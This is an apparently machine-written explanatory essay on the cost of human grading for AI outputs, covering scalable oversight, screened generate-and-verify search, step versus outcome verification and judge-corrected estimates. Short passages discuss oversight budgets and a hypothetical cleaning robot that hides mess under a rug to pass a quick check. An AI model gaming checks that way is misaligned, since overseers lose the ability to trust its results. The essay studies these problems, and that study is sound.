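# Human Grading as the Bottleneck: Training and Search on Tasks That People Must Judge

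## Why human grading can limit progress

Developers improve AI models largely by letting them attempt tasks and scoring the attempts. On some tasks, a program can score the attempt by running the model's code against tests or comparing a final number with the known answer. On many others, a person has to read the work and judge it. Human grading becomes a bottleneck when models produce work faster than qualified people can judge it.

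Replicating research is a good example. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to rebuild, from scratch, the experiments in 20 recent machine-learning papers. An expert needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, and the team ran 646 attempts. At twenty hours apiece, grading them all by hand would have taken one expert nearly 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, so the team built an automatic grader.

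Long mathematical proofs in ordinary language pose the same difficulty. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university-level proofs, 48 mathematicians and computer scientists worked for over 1,000 hours in total, each only on problems from fields in which they had published. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes expert evaluation as the gold standard for proofs and says that its cost limits research, but the paper's main results still rely on human experts.

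### From a judgement to a training signal

A *grader* is a person who judges a model's work. The simplest judgment is a number, which reinforcement learning uses as a *reward*. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This process then repeats. A grader can also compare two attempts and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train simulated robots. Since people can't read every attempt, developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict the graders' judgments and score the attempts they don't see.

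Training requires many judgements. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments. Training directly on expert scores took up to roughly 100,000 scored outputs. This was feasible because the "expert" was a stronger language model. A person spending fifteen minutes on each output would need about 25,000 hours to score that many.

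Judgements are also useful when they aren't used for training. In *parallel sampling*, a model makes many independent attempts at a task at once. Selecting one of N attempts is called *best-of-N*. Whatever accepts or rejects a candidate is the *verifier*. It may be a human grader, an *automatic checker* (a program that tests a solution mechanically, such as a unit test or a proof checker) or a *model judge* (a model that scores another model's work). With an automatic checker, checking a thousand attempts is hardly more trouble than checking ten. But if a model makes sixteen attempts at a proof, a human grader has to read all sixteen, and do the same for each new problem.

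*ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an agent for open mathematical problems, reports spending over $200 per problem, mostly on repeated calls to frontier models. A developer with more money can buy more attempts the same afternoon, but finding another mathematician who knows the subfield and can grade them takes longer.

### Two meanings of "partially gradable"

A task is *partially gradable* if no automatic test can grade the whole solution, but a person can judge parts of it or how good an unfinished solution is. This definition covers two situations that are easy to confuse.

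One kind of grading gives credit for incomplete or flawed work, usually with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that are each worth part of the credit. Starace and colleagues arranged their rubrics as trees, with 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements at the ends of the branches across the 20 papers. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the root is the final mark. An agent that writes correct code but never manages to run it still earns the points for the code. *QEDBENCH* uses a coarser scale for proofs, with six levels from 0 to 1, where 0.25 marks a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 marks a lapse in exposition.

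For some tasks, a program can test only some of the criteria. A fresh machine can run a replication script and log the output, but a judge has to decide whether the log supports the paper's finding. Similarly, tests can show that a software change fixed a bug, but somebody still has to look for security holes that the tests don't cover.

Partial credit gives training a more informative signal because it separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but it doesn't save the grader time. It may take longer, since the grader has to find and weigh every error instead of stopping at the first fatal one. Automatic tests on some of the criteria do save time, because they can reject failures before anyone reads them.

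### Cheap feedback, expensive feedback, and waiting

*Expensive feedback* is careful judgement by a qualified grader, which researchers treat as the standard of correctness. *Cheap feedback* is a less reliable signal at a far lower cost, from a model judge or from a hurried or less expert person. The model judge that Starace and colleagues built graded a submission for about $66. Measured against human grades, it reached an F1 score of 0.83. (F1 penalises both wrong passes and wrong fails; a perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing got 0.49.)

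That was in early 2025, and cheaper judges have since become fairly good at some tasks. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap models were statistically no worse than two frontier models at pass-or-fail verdicts on Olympiad proofs, for a tenth to a hundredth of the price. But those judges were given a reference solution, which open problems don't have.

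Automated feedback can also be wrong in ways that more of it won't fix. Two of the proofs from *ProofCouncil* solved an easier problem than the one the questioner had in mind. The system's critic, another model that looks for errors, works from the same reading of the question as the model that wrote the proof. It took an expert who knew what the question meant to catch the mistake. More critics with the same reading would presumably have missed it too.

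The *labelling budget* is the total money or time available for judging training examples. The *throughput* of the grading process is the number of judgements a given budget yields, and its *latency* is how long each judgement takes to arrive. If a hundred graders each need ten hours per proof, they deliver ten judgements an hour on average, but each judgement arrives ten hours after its grader starts. Hiring another hundred graders would double the throughput but not change the latency.

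A rubric can shorten the wait for a grade. Starace and colleagues split requirements until they estimated that an expert could check each one in under fifteen minutes, so in principle many graders could work on one submission at the same time. However, that estimate is for an expert who already knows the paper. Every extra grader has to read it first, so dividing the work produces a grade sooner but takes more expert time in total.

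Too little throughput means too few labels. Shlegeris (2024) points out in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that high latency causes separate problems. An AI agent that needs human approval for potentially catastrophic actions sits idle while it waits. Training that relies on a steady flow of new labels also works worse when the labels come late.

### How alignment research came to the question of cost

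Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, were worrying about the cost of feedback well before language models could write proofs. Paul Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback* starts with a contrast to image classification, where people label a set of photographs once and many later systems can train on the same labels. Scores can't be reused this way when people are grading a system's own output. Once graders have scored a question-answering system's answers, training changes the system, and it gives different answers that nobody has scored. A new system needs a new set of scores from the beginning.

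Training the system to imitate a fixed database of human answers could avoid the expense. Christiano objects that this gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. It also limits the system to human ways of answering, even on questions where it could do better than its reviewers.

He suggests three ways to reduce the need for human grading. The first is to train an evaluator, such as a reward model, to predict the graders' ratings, in parallel with the system it evaluates. The second is active learning, which directs graders to the cases most likely to be informative. The third is semi-supervised learning, which combines the few judged cases with the plentiful unjudged data. He leaves open whether the evaluator should give scores or comparisons, but he sees an advantage in comparisons because the standard ought to rise as the system improves. Scores would then need constant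 readjustment, while judgments that one answer is better than another would stay usable.

Recent experiments support his main point, that feedback becomes outdated. When Ye and Benton trained a model against a cheap model judge, scores from the expert, also a language model, rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps, even as the judge's scores kept climbing. Their method therefore stops training at that point, collects expert feedback on the model's current outputs and updates the judge. The experiments covered two tasks, with one or two training runs per method and no human experts, so they provide little evidence about how human experts' scores would change.

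*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) discusses the problem under the name *scalable oversight*. In its version, the designer knows the right objective, or at least can evaluate it, for instance by asking a person, but can't do so often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is how pleased the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail". No one can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on that check but would fail the long inspection.

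They also proposed a formal setting called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. A first experiment might reveal the reward in a random 10% of episodes and check whether the agent learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. This setup assumes that the occasional inspections give the right answer.

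Shlegeris defends that assumption for most of the cases he cares about. He thinks the more central case for scalable oversight is a system that takes too many actions for people to spend enough time on each, even though a person could eventually understand any one of them, rather than the usual example of actions too subtle for any human to understand. For such a system, the important quantity is the oversight budget per action, which is H/n hours when reviewers have H hours for n actions. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours for 10,000 code changes, or six minutes per change. If a proper review takes five hours, they can properly review 200 changes and must let the other 98% through unread.

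A reviewer in this setup needs to judge only how good a proposed bug fix is, not know the best possible fix, as a reply in the comments under Shlegeris's post explains. Shlegeris concedes that this distinction disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would use up the entire project's budget. He doesn't expect the first dangerous systems to act that subtly, because he expects them to be not much smarter than people, but he offers no measurements to support this forecast. If it holds, much depends on how many labels large models need, and he conjectures that the best plan may be to use far fewer, much more expensive labels.

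### Work beyond any grader

Other researchers define the problem by the limits of human ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This definition leaves out cost. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, uses the term to cover both the expense of frequent human evaluation and behaviour that is too complex for people to evaluate easily.

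The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, an article about Christiano's work, illustrates the limit with chess. A person who has not mastered the game may criticise a computer's move and find out later that the computer was right. Chess is an easier case because the result of the game provides a check on the person's judgment. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, describes a harder kind of work that he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, forecasts about the far future, and some of the theory of AI alignment. Experiments and formal proofs cannot settle these questions in time to be useful, so people can evaluate answers only by thinking and arguing about them. He considers the human record in conceptual research weak compared with that in the empirical sciences.

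Carlsmith partly accepts the argument that, because people already judge research by human experts, they should be able to judge AI research of the same standard. Work at the level of top human experts should be much easier to evaluate than superhuman work, and he is fairly optimistic about research that experiments can test. But he notes that people who assess a colleague's argument usually have other evidence too, such as signs that the colleague is trying to get it right and not just to impress them. That evidence is harder to get with an AI system, so evaluators have to rely more on the argument itself.

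The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If grading is too expensive, developers can hire more graders, use automatic tests to remove obvious failures, train an evaluator, or select the most informative cases for people to grade. All of these methods need at least a few correct human verdicts. If no person can judge the task correctly, spending more on grading won't produce those verdicts. Proposals for this situation change what people are asked to judge. One breaks a question into parts that a person can follow. Another, debate, has models argue opposite sides before a human judge. A third examines the process that produced the output, using the system's behaviour on tasks that people can check and evidence from its internal workings.

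These methods have doubters too. Carlsmith remarks that a giant team of average crowd workers seems badly placed to evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the job is divided. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in the arguments for the safety of such schemes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory running scalable oversight protocols in production.

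That paper also reports no known literature on how people themselves could keep up with reviewing AI work in bulk, for instance when models write the code and run the experiments for a research project. Ye and Benton come close to an exception, because they set out to study the case in which people could still judge the work but models produce it too fast. However, they focus on training a model rather than reviewing its finished work.

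One partial test of which diagnosis fits a task is to give qualified graders more time with the same piece of work and see whether their verdicts converge. If they do, the problem is probably a shortage of grading time, though graders can also share a blind spot and agree on something false. Shlegeris asks for similar research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources put into it. Philosophers still disagree about some arguments after centuries of study, but university-level proofs look like a task where more grading time would help. *QEDBENCH* gave each proof to two experts where possible and let a third settle disagreements, which makes sense only if there is a fact about the proof for the third expert to find.

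## Theory: what a search costs when people check the results

The simplest job for a grader is to help find one correct solution to one problem: a model makes attempts until the grader accepts one. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, put a price on this kind of search. Each attempt costs c_rew, which pays for generating it and for a cheap score from a model judge. Each check by the expensive verifier costs c_ver. The total is

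cost = c_rew × attempts + c_ver × checks.

The search may stop only when the verifier accepts an attempt, and the verifier's verdict counts as the truth. The verifiers in the paper's experiments are automatic, but c_ver could also be the fee a mathematician charges to check an attempt.

### When an attempt is worth checking

If the score suggests that an attempt has a chance h of being correct, the developer can discard it or pay to check it. J* is the expected cost of starting the search again and making the best choice at each step, so discarding the attempt has an expected cost of J*. Checking it costs c_ver, and with probability 1 − h the attempt fails and the search starts again, so the expected cost is c_ver + (1 − h) × J*. Checking is cheaper whenever h is greater than c_ver/J*.

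That ratio is the threshold τ*. A developer who knows the odds should check an attempt only if its chance of passing exceeds τ*, and the whole search then costs c_ver/τ* on average. One more equation fixes the value of τ*:

c_ver × E[max(h − τ*, 0)] = τ* × c_rew,

where E is the average over attempts. It means that one more attempt should save, on average, exactly what it costs. Dughmi and colleagues prove that a single value of τ* satisfies the equation. They also prove that a developer who knows the odds gains nothing by keeping rejected attempts for later.

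Starting over takes more work on a hard problem than on an easier one, so τ* is lower. Under this rule, an attempt that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be worth grading on a hard problem even if it should be discarded on an easier one.

*Screening* means using cheap feedback to decide which attempts reach the grader. If q is the share of attempts that pass the screen, and s is the share that both pass and are correct, each attempt costs c_rew + c_ver·q on average and ends the search with probability s. The expected cost is therefore

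J = (c_rew + c_ver·q)/s.

The expected number of gradings is q/s. If a quarter of the attempts that pass the screen are correct, the grader reads four of them on average.

### One search in dollars

Assume that an attempt costs $1 including its score, that a two-hour grading costs $200, and that one attempt in 50 is correct. Without a screen, the search takes 50 attempts and 50 gradings on average and costs $10,050. Making attempts ten times cheaper would cut the bill by $45, less than 0.5%, while halving the grader's fee would cut the bill nearly in half.

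With a screen that passes 80% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, the share of attempts that pass is q = 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065, and the share that are correct and pass is s = 0.016. The cost falls to (1 + 200 × 0.065)/0.016 = $875, and people grade about four attempts.

| Screen | Attempts | Gradings | Cost | Cost if attempts are ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | $10,050 | $10,005 |
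| Passes 80% of correct and 5% of wrong attempts | 62.5 | 4.1 | $875 | $819 |
| Passes 80% of correct and 1% of wrong attempts | 62.5 | 1.6 | $385 | $329 |
| Perfect | 50 | 1 | $250 | $205 |

With the 5% screen, the threshold τ* is 200/875, or about 0.23. Attempts that pass the screen are correct 25% of the time, so they are barely worth grading, and those that fail are correct only 0.4% of the time, so they are not. With the 1% screen, the threshold rises to 0.52, and an attempt with a 25% chance of being correct would no longer be worth grading for $200.

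The saving depends mostly on the screen's *false accept rate*, the share of wrong attempts that it lets through. Missing a fifth of the correct attempts adds little to the bill, because another attempt costs only a dollar. But the bill more than doubles if the screen lets through 5% of the wrong attempts instead of 1%. Cheaper attempts save 18% with a perfect screen and almost nothing without one.

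A screen that does well on one problem may do badly on a harder one. If only one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the 5% screen sends the grader about 63 attempts for each success, and the search costs about $13,900. The screen still passes 5% of wrong attempts, but there are many more of them for each correct one.

The screen's price also matters because every attempt is screened. At the *PaperBench* judge's $66 per submission, the 5% screen would raise the cost of the original search from $875 to $5,000, which is still half the cost without a screen.

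All this assumes that the grader makes no errors. Suppose instead that she accepts every correct solution and one wrong solution in 50. Without a screen, about half of the solutions she accepts would be wrong, since wrong attempts outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1. With the 5% screen, about 6% would be wrong, if her mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. So a screen can reduce the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, as well as save the grader time. It reduces that share much less if she and the screen make the same kind of error.

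### From dollars to hours

Dughmi and colleagues leave parallel generation and checking to future work, but arithmetic gives a rough idea of the waiting time. Suppose each attempt takes an hour to run and a single grader takes two hours to check it. Without a screen, running and grading 50 attempts one after another takes 150 hours. Running the attempts in parallel reduces this only to about 101 hours, because the grader still needs 100.

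With the 5% screen, the serial search takes about 71 hours, and the grader works for eight of them. Running attempts in parallel would save more than 60 hours. If a developer launched 200 at once, at least one correct attempt would pass the screen in 96% of cases, and the grader could then read those that passed, one at a time. Allowing for the occasional second batch, the search would take about nine hours and cost about $1,020, including roughly $145 for attempts that turn out to be unnecessary.

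Getting an answer even faster requires more graders. About 13 of the 200 attempts would pass the screen, and 13 graders could read them all at once. The answer would arrive after three hours, for about $2,800 per batch. Running attempts in parallel adds only model costs, but most of the extra money here pays experts for gradings that a single grader would have skipped after finding the first correct solution.

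### Searching without knowing the odds

In practice nobody knows in advance how often a model will solve a new problem, or what a given score implies about correctness. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm called ADAP, which needs only the two prices and a ranking of the attempts. It works in rounds:

1. Set a spending level for the round, twice the level of the round before.
2. List the combinations of attempts and checks that cost about that much, using only powers of two. Take the largest number of attempts and the largest number of checks on the list.
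3. Draw twice that number of new attempts, and add them to the unchecked attempts left over from earlier rounds.
4. Rank the whole pool by score and check from the top down, up to six times the listed number of checks. Stop as soon as the verifier accepts an attempt.
5. If every check fails, remove the failures from the pool and begin the next round.

If an attempt costs $1 and a grading costs $200, the first round with enough budget for a grading draws 64 attempts and allows six gradings. The next round draws 512 more attempts and allows twelve gradings. The search on an easy problem will probably end in the first of these rounds and avoid the cost of later ones.

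The paper proves that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the cost for someone who knows all the odds. This bound is the product of three factors: up to 4 from rounding to powers of two, up to 16 because a round may spend that many times its nominal level, and about 2.4 from the rounds before and after the right one.

This guarantee is useless for setting a budget. In the example, its limit is 154 times $875, or about $135,000, while grading every attempt without a screen costs only $10,050. The guarantee does rule out a penalty that keeps growing as problems get harder or graders get more expensive.

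It holds only if a higher score never means a lower chance of success. Suppose attempts come in 50 equally common kinds, each with its own score, and only one kind is correct. Someone who knows the right score waits for it to appear and spends $250, including one grading. Someone who doesn't know it has to grade the kinds one at a time, which takes about 25 gradings and costs over $5,000. With no assumption about the scores, the worst-case penalty is at least a quarter of the ratio c_ver/c_rew, so misleading scores do more damage when grading is expensive. At these prices, the penalty is at least a factor of 50.

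The assumption could easily fail for a model that has trained against its own judge. Ye and Benton found a gap between the judge's scores and the expert's. If that gap also appears among attempts at a single problem, the judge may give its highest scores to polished but wrong attempts, and ADAP would send those to the grader first.

The team tested ADAP on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Small open models made 512 attempts at each problem, and another model scored them. A check cost ten times as much as an attempt. ADAP solved every problem, at an average cost of 1,819 units on HMMT and 748 on LiveCodeBench. The team compared it with fixed plans, which use the same number of attempts and the same number of checks on every problem. The lowest-cost fixed plan that always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much as ADAP on HMMT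 and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench. At the same cost as ADAP, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74% of trials on HMMT and 88% on LiveCodeBench.

The fixed plan is a fairly weak baseline. If the planner may choose a new plan for each random ordering of the attempts, the ratios fall to 2.5 and 5.1. A planner who knows in hindsight how hard each problem is, and sorts the problems into ten classes, has 51% of ADAP's cost on HMMT and 63% on LiveCodeBench, but nobody has that knowledge when the problem is new.

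Applying these results to human graders is an inference. The HMMT verifier compared the final answer with the published one, and the LiveCodeBench verifier ran hidden tests. The highest price ratio tested was 30, compared with 200 in the example above. The team also excluded problems that no attempt had solved, which removed 33 of the 60 HMMT problems. ADAP never stops on a problem the model can't solve, so anyone paying a human grader would also need a spending limit.

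One encouraging part of the HMMT result is that ADAP saved money overall even though the judge's scores were poor. On average, the judge ranked a random correct attempt above a random wrong one only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On 30% of the problems, it did no better than guessing.

### Accepting work on the cheap check alone

ADAP accepts an attempt only after a resource-intensive check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system that can accept or reject an answer based only on the score from a check that uses fewer resources, or call for what they term strong verification, which includes inspection by a person. They prove that the best policy has two thresholds. It rejects answers that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends those in between to the strong verifier.

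The proof assumes a *calibrated* score, meaning that 70% of the answers scored 0.7, for example, are correct. If accepting a wrong answer does $10,000 of damage and grading an answer costs $200, accepting without grading makes sense only when the chance of error is below 2%. The 5% screen is good enough for rejecting work, but attempts that pass it are wrong 75% of the time, which is far too often to accept them without grading.

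To save gradings, a judge's scores have to be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. A judge that gives every attempt a 2% chance of success is perfectly calibrated if 2% of attempts succeed, but it saves no gradings.

Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns the thresholds as it goes, without assuming calibration. It sends a small random sample of the cases the judge is confident about to the strong verifier too. Otherwise nobody would check those cases, and the judge's confident mistakes would go unnoticed.

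### Grading unfinished work

So far, the grader has only accepted or rejected finished attempts. On a partially gradable task, she can often do more, such as judging the first step before the model writes the second. If a correct solution needs several correct steps in a row, this greatly changes how much grading the search needs.

If a solution has six steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time once the earlier steps are right, a complete attempt is correct with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Blind sampling therefore needs about 1,372 full solutions on average to find a correct one. If a grader instead judges each step and the model retries until the step is right, each step takes an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, tries, so all six take about 20 judgements.

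This is a version of a theorem by Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. In their example, a model must produce one particular string of D binary digits and guesses each digit at random. Checking only complete strings takes D × 2^D calls to the model on average, while checking after every digit takes 2D. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

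The saving comes mainly from keeping the correct part of a failed attempt, rather than from reading less. Suppose the model writes complete solutions and the grader stops reading each one at the first mistake. She reads an average of only 1.4 steps per attempt, but 1,372 attempts still require about 1,960 step judgements. If the model instead keeps everything before the mistake and rewrites the rest, the total falls back to 20. The grader therefore doesn't have to supervise every step as the model writes it. She can mark the first error in each full draft, and this takes about 15 drafts.

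Judging less often gives a result in between. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines this kind of partial supervision for training data, with a label after every k steps. Applied to the six-step search, with grading at $200 for a full solution and proportionally less for a part, it gives these costs:

| The grader judges | Judgements | Steps the model writes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| every step | 20 | 20 | $670 |
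| every two steps | 33 | 67 | $2,200 |
| every three steps | 74 | 222 | $7,400 |
| only finished solutions | 1,372 | 8,230 | $276,000 |

Even with a perfect screen on finished solutions, the search would cost about $1,570, because the model would still have to write 1,372 of them. Grading steps is cheaper than that if each step judgement costs less than about $78.

The advantage of judging each step shrinks as the model improves. If each step is right 95% of the time, a finished solution is correct 74% of the time, and the grader needs about 1.4 full gradings or 6.3 step judgements. If judging a step costs a sixth as much as grading a full solution, judging steps is still slightly cheaper. If she has to reread the context each time and a step costs $50 to judge, grading the finished solution is cheaper.

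Parallel calls also help with step grading, mainly by reducing the waiting. Suppose the model proposes eight versions of each step at once and the grader reads them until she finds a correct one. She still makes about 20 judgements, because each proposal she reads has a 30% chance of being right. But at least one of the eight is right 94% of the time, so the number of rounds falls from 20 to about 6.4. The model makes about 51 calls instead of 20, which costs a few extra dollars.

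How much time this saves depends on what causes the delay. If the model takes 10 minutes to write a step and the grader takes 20 minutes to judge it, the serial search lasts 10 hours. Eight parallel proposals reduce that only to 7.7 hours, because grading still takes 6.7 hours. If the grader answers only once a day, the serial search's 20 rounds take 20 days and the parallel search's 6.4 rounds take about a week. Eight graders who read the eight proposals simultaneously could finish in about 3.2 hours, but they would make 51 judgements instead of 20.

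Screening reduces the number of judgements the grader must make. If the 5% screen worked as well on steps as on full solutions, the model would write 25 steps and the grader would judge about seven of them, one more than the minimum of six.

### Steps that look good and lead nowhere

These figures depend on what counts as a correct step. The step verifier that Botta and colleagues analyse accepts an unfinished solution exactly when some continuation would complete it correctly. A grader usually knows less than this. She can tell that a lemma is true, but perhaps not that it will help prove the theorem.

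Suppose the grader still approves 30% of proposed steps and never approves a false statement, but one approved step in ten is a dead end that nobody notices until the solution is finished. Then only 53% of finished solutions work, and the search needs about 38 judgements instead of 20. If half of the approved steps are dead ends, one finished solution in 64 works and the search needs 1,280 judgements, so almost all of the benefit is lost.

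On some tasks, no one can be expected to judge unfinished work perfectly. Botta and colleagues consider a version of the knapsack problem in which the solver must choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice takes only addition. But anyone who could always tell whether a partial choice can still reach the total could solve the problem by checking each number in turn. Since finding a solution is computationally hard in general, judging partial choices must be hard too.

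They also construct a task on which unfinished work gives no information. The model's behaviour at the last step depends on whether the earlier digits match a hidden string, and nothing reveals a partial match. Without a step verifier, any method needs at least 2^(D−1) calls on average in the worst case. In a real task of this kind, an idea would show no sign of promise until it was complete. Dividing such work into steps would add to the grader's reading without adding anything useful to judge.

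### Small errors over many steps

Grading errors also build up. Suppose the grader approves every correct step and 5% of wrong ones. About 90% of the steps she approves are then correct. Over six steps, only 52% of the finished solutions are free of errors, and over 60 steps, about 0.1% are. A full grading at the end would catch the bad solutions. For the six-step task, the search would then take about 35 step judgements and two full gradings on average, still far fewer than 1,372 gradings.

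Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study verifiers that estimate how promising an unfinished text is. In one example, a model writes a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The verifier overrates every text ending in *a* by a small factor, which makes *a* slightly too likely at each step. With a 10% overrating and 400 letters, the typical number of *a*'s is too high by about one standard deviation. Measured in standard deviations, this excess grows with the square root of the length.

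The strings in that example still contain no c, so they are correct solutions, but the method produces them in the wrong proportions. This is a problem for someone who wants a representative sample, but not for a search that needs only one correct answer.

In their more important example, the verifier's estimate arrives one step late, so it reflects the quality of the previous step, not the current one. A method that only moves forward gains nothing from this estimate, but one that can go back can use it to detect that the previous step was bad.

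At each point, their algorithm, VGB, randomly adds a step or erases the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's estimates. If the estimates are off by no more than a constant factor and the finished text can be checked reliably, the output can be made as close as desired to the correct distribution, and the errors no longer grow with the length of the text.

With perfect estimates, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of steps. With VGB, it grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps, and a modified version would reduce that to the square. Going from 10 steps to 100 would therefore multiply the number of calls by at least 100 rather than by 10. That may be acceptable when a model judge supplies the estimates. A human grader could reuse her earlier verdicts when the algorithm returns to a text, but she would still have to judge many more unfinished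 texts than in the forward-only search.

### Learning from whole solutions or from steps

The gap between 20 judgements and 1,372 gradings applies to finding one solution. It doesn't imply that training a model requires *step labels* (judgements on single steps) rather than *outcome labels* (judgements on the final result). Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcome labels is not fundamentally harder than learning from step labels.

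Their method starts with a fixed set of solutions, each with a single total score. It looks for a way to assign rewards to steps so that the rewards in each solution add up to its total. It then trains on these estimated step rewards as if a grader had supplied them. The error in predicting how well a new model will score is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ)/n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of labelled solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures how much more often the new model reaches any particular situation, and makes a particular choice there, than the model that produced the data.

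Totals can be enough to work out which steps deserve credit if many solutions pass through the same situation by different routes. Within one solution, an overrated step and an underrated step can cancel out and leave the total correct. But the errors can't cancel in all of the solutions, so comparing the totals exposes them.

This explanation also shows where the result may not help. The result depends on totals that are sums of step rewards, which are more like the total mark on a rubric than a verdict of right or wrong. It also depends on different solutions passing through the same situations. When a language model writes text, its situation is everything it has written so far, so two drafts never share a situation again after they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes as large as the corresponding measure for whole solutions.

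In the six-step example, a model that always chooses the correct step makes that choice 3.3 times as often as the original model. C is 3.3 if the situation is defined as only the number of the current step, and 1,372 if it is defined as the entire text so far. The larger value is the same number as in the blind search, but here it increases the amount of training data needed.

Even where the theorem applies, it leaves out factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, H. For a given error, the bound on the number of labelled solutions grows with H cubed, which is 216 for six steps. This is an upper limit, so the actual difference may be smaller, but the theorem gives little assurance to a developer with a small labelling budget.

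*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion for learners that collect new data as they go. It gives an efficient algorithm for learning from outcomes under suitable conditions, but also proves that outcome feedback can be exponentially worse than feedback on each step. This is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, who assume that the data already cover the situations that matter. A learner that must find those situations itself is closer to the blind search.

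A developer can also make step labels from outcome checks. The model continues an unfinished solution many times, and the share of continuations that succeed is an estimate of its chance of succeeding from that point. Jia and colleagues prove that the right reward for a step is its *advantage*, meaning how much it raises the expected result compared with the model's average choice at the same point. Rewarding the expected result itself can train the wrong behaviour. The extra continuations cost little with an automatic checker, but if a human grader charges $200 per solution, grading ten continuations from each of six steps would cost $12,000 for a single original solution.

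## Theory: how far a few human judgements can be stretched

The searches above end when a grader accepts one solution. Developers also need to know how often a model is right across thousands of tasks, for instance to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Graders can't read every answer, so developers have to estimate this rate.

### Correcting a judge with a small sample

Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs and a developer wants to know what share are correct. Mathematicians could grade a random 100, which gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Having a model judge score all 10,000 would be more precise, but the estimate could be wrong because the judge may be too lenient. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two by using the human grades to correct the estimate from the judge's scores. The method gives valid confidence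 intervals without any assumptions about the judge.

If a correct proof counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the estimate is

average human grade + λ × (judge's average on ungraded proofs − judge's average on graded proofs).

The weight λ sets how much the judge's grades count towards the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. A lenient judge is, on average, equally lenient towards both groups of proofs, so the leniency cancels out.

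Say the mathematicians find 55 of their 100 proofs correct. The judge accepts 50 of those 55 and 15 of the 45 wrong ones, or 65 in total. It also accepts 68% of the ungraded proofs. With λ = 1, the estimate is 55 + (68 − 65) = 58%. Using the judge alone would have given an estimate of about 68%.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(h − λj)/n + λ² × Var(j)/m,

where h is the human grade, j is the judge's score, n is the number of graded proofs and m is the number of ungraded ones. The first term is usually much larger, because n is small. In the example, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points from the human grades alone and 4.4 with λ = 1. The best weight is about 0.62, which moves the estimate to 57% and lowers the standard error to 4.0. It would take about 156 human gradings to do as well without the judge.

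With unlimited judge scores, weighted optimally, n human gradings are as informative as n/(1 − r²) human gradings without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades. Here r is about 0.6, although the judge and the mathematicians agree on 80% of the proofs.

A developer can also use the same 100 grades to measure the judge's error rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this to test whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of sound answers. A model that fails 10% of the time will have 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.10, or 13.5%, of its answers flagged, so the developer compares the share of answers the judge flags with 13.5% instead of 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimate itself and allows them to differ between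 kinds of output, which helps if a judge is reliable on algebra but poor on geometry.

### How many judge scores to buy

Judge scores also cost money. If each human grading costs $200 and each judge score costs $1, grading 100 proofs and scoring all 10,000 costs $30,000. Getting the same precision from human grading alone would take 156 gradings and cost about $31,000, so using the judge saves only about $1,000.

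Scoring fewer proofs is much better value. Minimising the total cost for a given precision gives

proofs scored per proof graded = r/√(1 − r²) × √(price of a grading/price of a score).

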